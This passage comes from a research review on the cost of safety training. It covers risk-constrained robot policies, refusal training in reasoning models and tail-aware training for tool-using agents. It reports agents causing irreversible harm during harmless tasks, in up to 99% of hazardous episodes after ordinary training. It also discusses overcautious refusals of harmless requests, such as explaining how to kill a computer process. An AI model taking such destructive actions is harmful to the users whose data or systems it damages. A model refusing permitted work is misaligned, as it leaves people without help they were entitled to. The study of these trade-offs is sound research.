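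The constrained agents sometimes had higher mean returns than PPO when the environment changed. Zeng and Dixit tested ten trained policies per risk level in eight new simulated settings. With drifting errors in the measured speed or a delay in the motor commands, agents trained with a limit on the worst 5% of returns had nearly twice PPO's mean return. PPO had the highest mean on a sloping floor and with altered motor strength, which Zeng and Dixit describe as the conditions closest to training.

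This is consistent with the rule that a constraint cannot raise the optimum, because that rule compares policies in the same environment. A policy that is optimal on flat ground in simulation may not be optimal when the robot's sensors drift. The constrained robot earned a higher return because its behaviour was more robust to such changes.

In tests on a physical robot, the results depended on conditions in the same way. The table gives each policy's success rate and reward per second over 15 runs on each surface.

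| Surface | PPO | Limit on worst 25% | Limit on worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100%, 1.35 | 100%, 1.31 | 100%, 1.05 |
| Ramp | 30%, 1.18 | 70%, 1.32 | 55%, 0.95 |
| Grass with hidden obstacles | 55%, 1.09 | 60%, 1.14 | 85%, 1.01 |

On flat ground, the 25% limit made almost no difference to reward, and the 5% limit lowered it. On the ramp, the 25% limit improved both reward and success, while the most cautious policy sometimes took steps too short to climb. The differences in reward are small compared with the variation between runs, but the difference in success on the ramp is large.

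### Reasoning models before and after safety training

Developers usually make language models safer by training them on examples of good behaviour, such as refusals of harmful requests, without setting an explicit limit. Researchers call any resulting loss of ability an alignment tax or safety tax.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured this loss in models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They trained s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, for five passes over 1,000 safety examples. One set, DirectRefusal, paired each harmful question with a short fixed thought and a refusal. The other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning. They measured capability by average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one graduate-level science test, and safety by the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

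| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but reduced accuracy to below its level before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy by 7 points and halved harmful answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

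Their results for other models weaken that conclusion. Training a model called LIMO on SafeChain lowered its science accuracy from 49.5% to 41.4%, while harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since LIMO became no safer, a gain in safety cannot explain its lost accuracy. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on SafeChain lowered science accuracy by only 1 point, or two of 198 questions, and harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's examples came from a model related to this one, and Huang and colleagues suspected that familiar data does less damage.

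It is not obvious why learning to refuse would make a model worse at algebra. The damage may come from training on 1,000 short answers, which could teach the model to stop reasoning early or overwrite what it had learned. Training a control model on equally short answers to harmless questions would help separate the effect of short answers from the effect of learning to refuse. But length is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off. It also describes a method that protects reasoning by freezing the weights that matter most for it.

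### Removing the conflict between safety and reasoning

If the loss comes from training that disturbs existing skills, a better procedure should reduce it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the problem as forgetting and restricts updates that would damage general ability. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method for reasoning models and rewards both safety and correct reasoning.

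At each step they compare the direction that improves safety, s, with the direction that improves reasoning, r. If the two conflict, meaning that s·r is negative, they replace s with

s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) r

This is the closest direction to s that does not reduce reasoning, at least for a very small step. For example, if r is (1, 0) and s is (−1, 2), the new safety direction is (0, 2), which removes the part of s that would harm reasoning and keeps the rest.

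Sun and colleagues report better safety and fewer unnecessary refusals with no loss of general reasoning, in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. This is strong evidence that improving safety doesn't have to weaken reasoning. However, their method in effect makes reasoning the constraint and safety the objective. If s were (−1, 0), the formula would reduce it to zero, and the step would not improve safety. Because of this problem, they choose reasoning examples that conflict as little as possible with safety.

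Their training also includes new mathematics and coding problems, so a model could match its earlier accuracy and still score lower than it would have with the same practice and no safety training. They define the overall tax by comparing the model before and after training, which would miss this loss, although their analysis of individual steps does use a reasoning-only comparison.

Studies also define the tax differently. *SAVeR²* defines it as a drop in performance on harmless reasoning problems. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) measures how much less useful a model is on harmless questions than an unaligned model in the same language. A model that refuses to explain how to kill a computer process would do worse on this measure, but its score on a mathematics test would not change. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the work needed to adopt a method. Its own approach, which adds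 synthetic text about AI to the pretraining data, had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together without assuming that safety reduces usefulness. This fits the evidence better than the approach in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which defines the tax as an inevitable loss of general performance and so presupposes that a loss occurs.

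### Agents that cause harm during harmless tasks

A language model that can delete files or send email may cause harm even when the user asks for nothing harmful. Refusing such requests would make the agent useless, so it has to carry them out carefully. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) objects that tests that only record whether an agent refuses or complies don't measure whether it stayed within its granted authority.

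*TAP* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeTask, a benchmark of 1,295 tasks. In about 12% of episodes, there is a hidden hazard, and acting without checking first is likely to cause irreversible damage. The agent can check before it acts, but each check slightly lowers its reward.

Suppose acting directly earns 1 in nine episodes out of ten and −1 in the tenth, while checking always earns 0.7. Acting directly has the higher mean, 0.8. Under the exponential criterion with β = −2, acting directly is worth only 0.08 and checking is still worth 0.7, so a risk-averse agent checks. Dong and colleagues argue that this criterion better represents what users want, since most people would accept a slightly lower average return to avoid a rare disaster.

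Their method, tail-aware post-training (TAP), modifies GRPO. Both methods first standardize the rewards of several attempts at the same task by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. GRPO uses the standardized reward z to decide how strongly to encourage or discourage each attempt. TAP uses

1 − exp(βz) / [average of exp(βz) over the attempts]

with β = −2. Apart from a constant factor, this is the formula that Jiang and colleagues used with positive β for mathematical reasoning, except that they did not standardize the rewards first. The table applies the methods to 16 attempts, using the rewards from the example.

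| Attempts | Reward | GRPO | GRPO, penalty × 8 | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 act directly and succeed | 1 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 check first | 0.7 | −0.25 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 1 acts directly and causes harm | −1 | −3.76 | −3.87 | −14.9 |

GRPO discourages checking in this group. TAP encourages checking almost as much as it encourages a successful shortcut, and it strongly discourages the harmful attempt. Making the penalty eight times larger hardly changes the weight on the harmful attempt, because the larger penalty also increases the spread that standardization divides by. In a group without any harm, the penalty has no effect, and GRPO gives each check a weight of −2.08.

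This qualifies the claim that the mean reward is to blame. An agent that maximized the mean would start checking if the penalty rose from 1 to 8, since acting directly would then earn only 0.1 on average. GRPO's standardization prevents the penalty from having its full effect. TAP would also discourage checking in a group where no attempt caused harm, because attempts that checked would be the worst. Dong and colleagues made such groups less common by including the hazard in 40% of training episodes, then reweighted the episodes to match the hazard's normal frequency.

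They trained three open models with up to 8 billion weights. In the table, the first figure is the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm, and the second is the share of hazard-free episodes in which the agent completed the task.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with a harm limit | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.6% / 96.7% | 99.7% / 99.7% | 99.1% / 99.4% | 66.5% / 99.0% |
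| OLMo-3-7B | 84.8% / 88.2% | 99.3% / 98.9% | 97.2% / 97.8% | 81.6% / 94.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78.9% / 95.9% | 99.0% / 99.5% | 96.8% / 95.8% | 56.9% / 94.8% |

Ordinary training made every model less safe, while TAP made each one safer than it was before training but lowered completion rates by 1 to 5 points compared with GRPO. On a second benchmark, CAPE-Bench, Qwen trained with TAP learned to ask permission almost every time and caused no harm. It completed 94.9% of tasks, compared with 85.9% with GRPO and 64.8% before training. OLMo's completion rate on the same benchmark was 10 points lower with TAP than with GRPO.

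The completion score leaves out hazardous episodes, so causing harm doesn't lower it. Suppose an episode instead counts as a success if the agent either completes a hazard-free task or avoids harm in a hazardous one. With hazards in 12.4% of episodes, Qwen would score about 91% on SafeTask with TAP and 87% with GRPO. Gemma would also do slightly better with TAP (88% against 87%), although both models score lower with TAP on completion alone. OLMo would do slightly worse with TAP (85% against 87%).

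TAP succeeded without predicting a return distribution, since it only reweights the rewards of a group of attempts. Its exponential weighting also needed standardization. Without it, harm rose to 90.8% for OLMo and 99.6% for Gemma, both above their levels before training.

The version of GRPO with a harm limit, which used a Lagrangian, hardly reduced harm. If the limit required less harm and some policy could meet it, an exact solution would have met it, which suggests a problem with training. A limit that training does not enforce may barely reduce performance, but only because it provides little protection.

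Dong and colleagues also tested general ability on instruction-following and function-calling tasks. Models trained with TAP scored close to the untrained models on most of these tasks, while GRPO lowered Qwen's scores by up to 5 points. Gemma was an exception, as its accuracy at recognizing that no available tool was suitable fell from 50.8% to 37.5% on one test and from 57.0% to 42.4% on another. That loss matters for safety too, because an agent that calls tools unnecessarily has more chances to cause harm.

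### What a better critic can change

Better predictions can reduce the return lost to a safety limit if uncertainty forces the agent to leave a margin. Suppose the agent from the opening example must keep its accident rate below 5%, but its estimate of the rate could be wrong by 2 percentage points. To be sure of meeting the limit, it has to aim for 3%, which gives a return of 9.22. If the estimate could be wrong by only 0.5 points, the agent could aim for 4.5% and get a return of 9.39. Perfect prediction would raise the return to 9.44, but the remaining loss of 0.56 comes from the limit itself.

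A more accurate critic can also lower an agent's return if the agent was breaking its limit. If the critic estimated A's accident rate at only 5%, the agent would always use A and earn 10. Correcting this estimate would lower its return to 9.44. On PointGoal, the agent with the quantile critic likewise earned less than the agent with the normal critic, but the second agent's cost was well above the limit.

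Prediction matters most for rare disasters because there are few examples of them. With 1,000 episodes, an estimate of the average loss in the worst 0.1% depends on a single episode. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, estimate such losses by fitting a curve to a larger set of bad outcomes and extending it to more extreme ones. They trained neural networks to protect a financial position against market movements. Their method produced smaller losses than ordinary CVaR training in extreme scenarios and behaved similarly in normal ones. This is direct evidence that modelling the tail can help an agent meet a safety goal, but both methods were risk-averse, so the comparison does not measure how much risk aversion lowers average performance.

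The gains of C51 and similar agents are much weaker evidence that safety constraints reduce performance only slightly. These gains may come from easier training, which can help an unconstrained agent as much as a constrained one. If a better critic raised both agents' returns by 1, the difference between their returns would stay the same.

A critic also cannot change which behaviour earns the most. If driving through a hazardous area earns the most reward but would break the safety limit, an agent with perfect predictions still has to take the longer route. In the opening example, an agent with a limit of 0% stands still and earns nothing, however accurately it predicts the returns of A and B.
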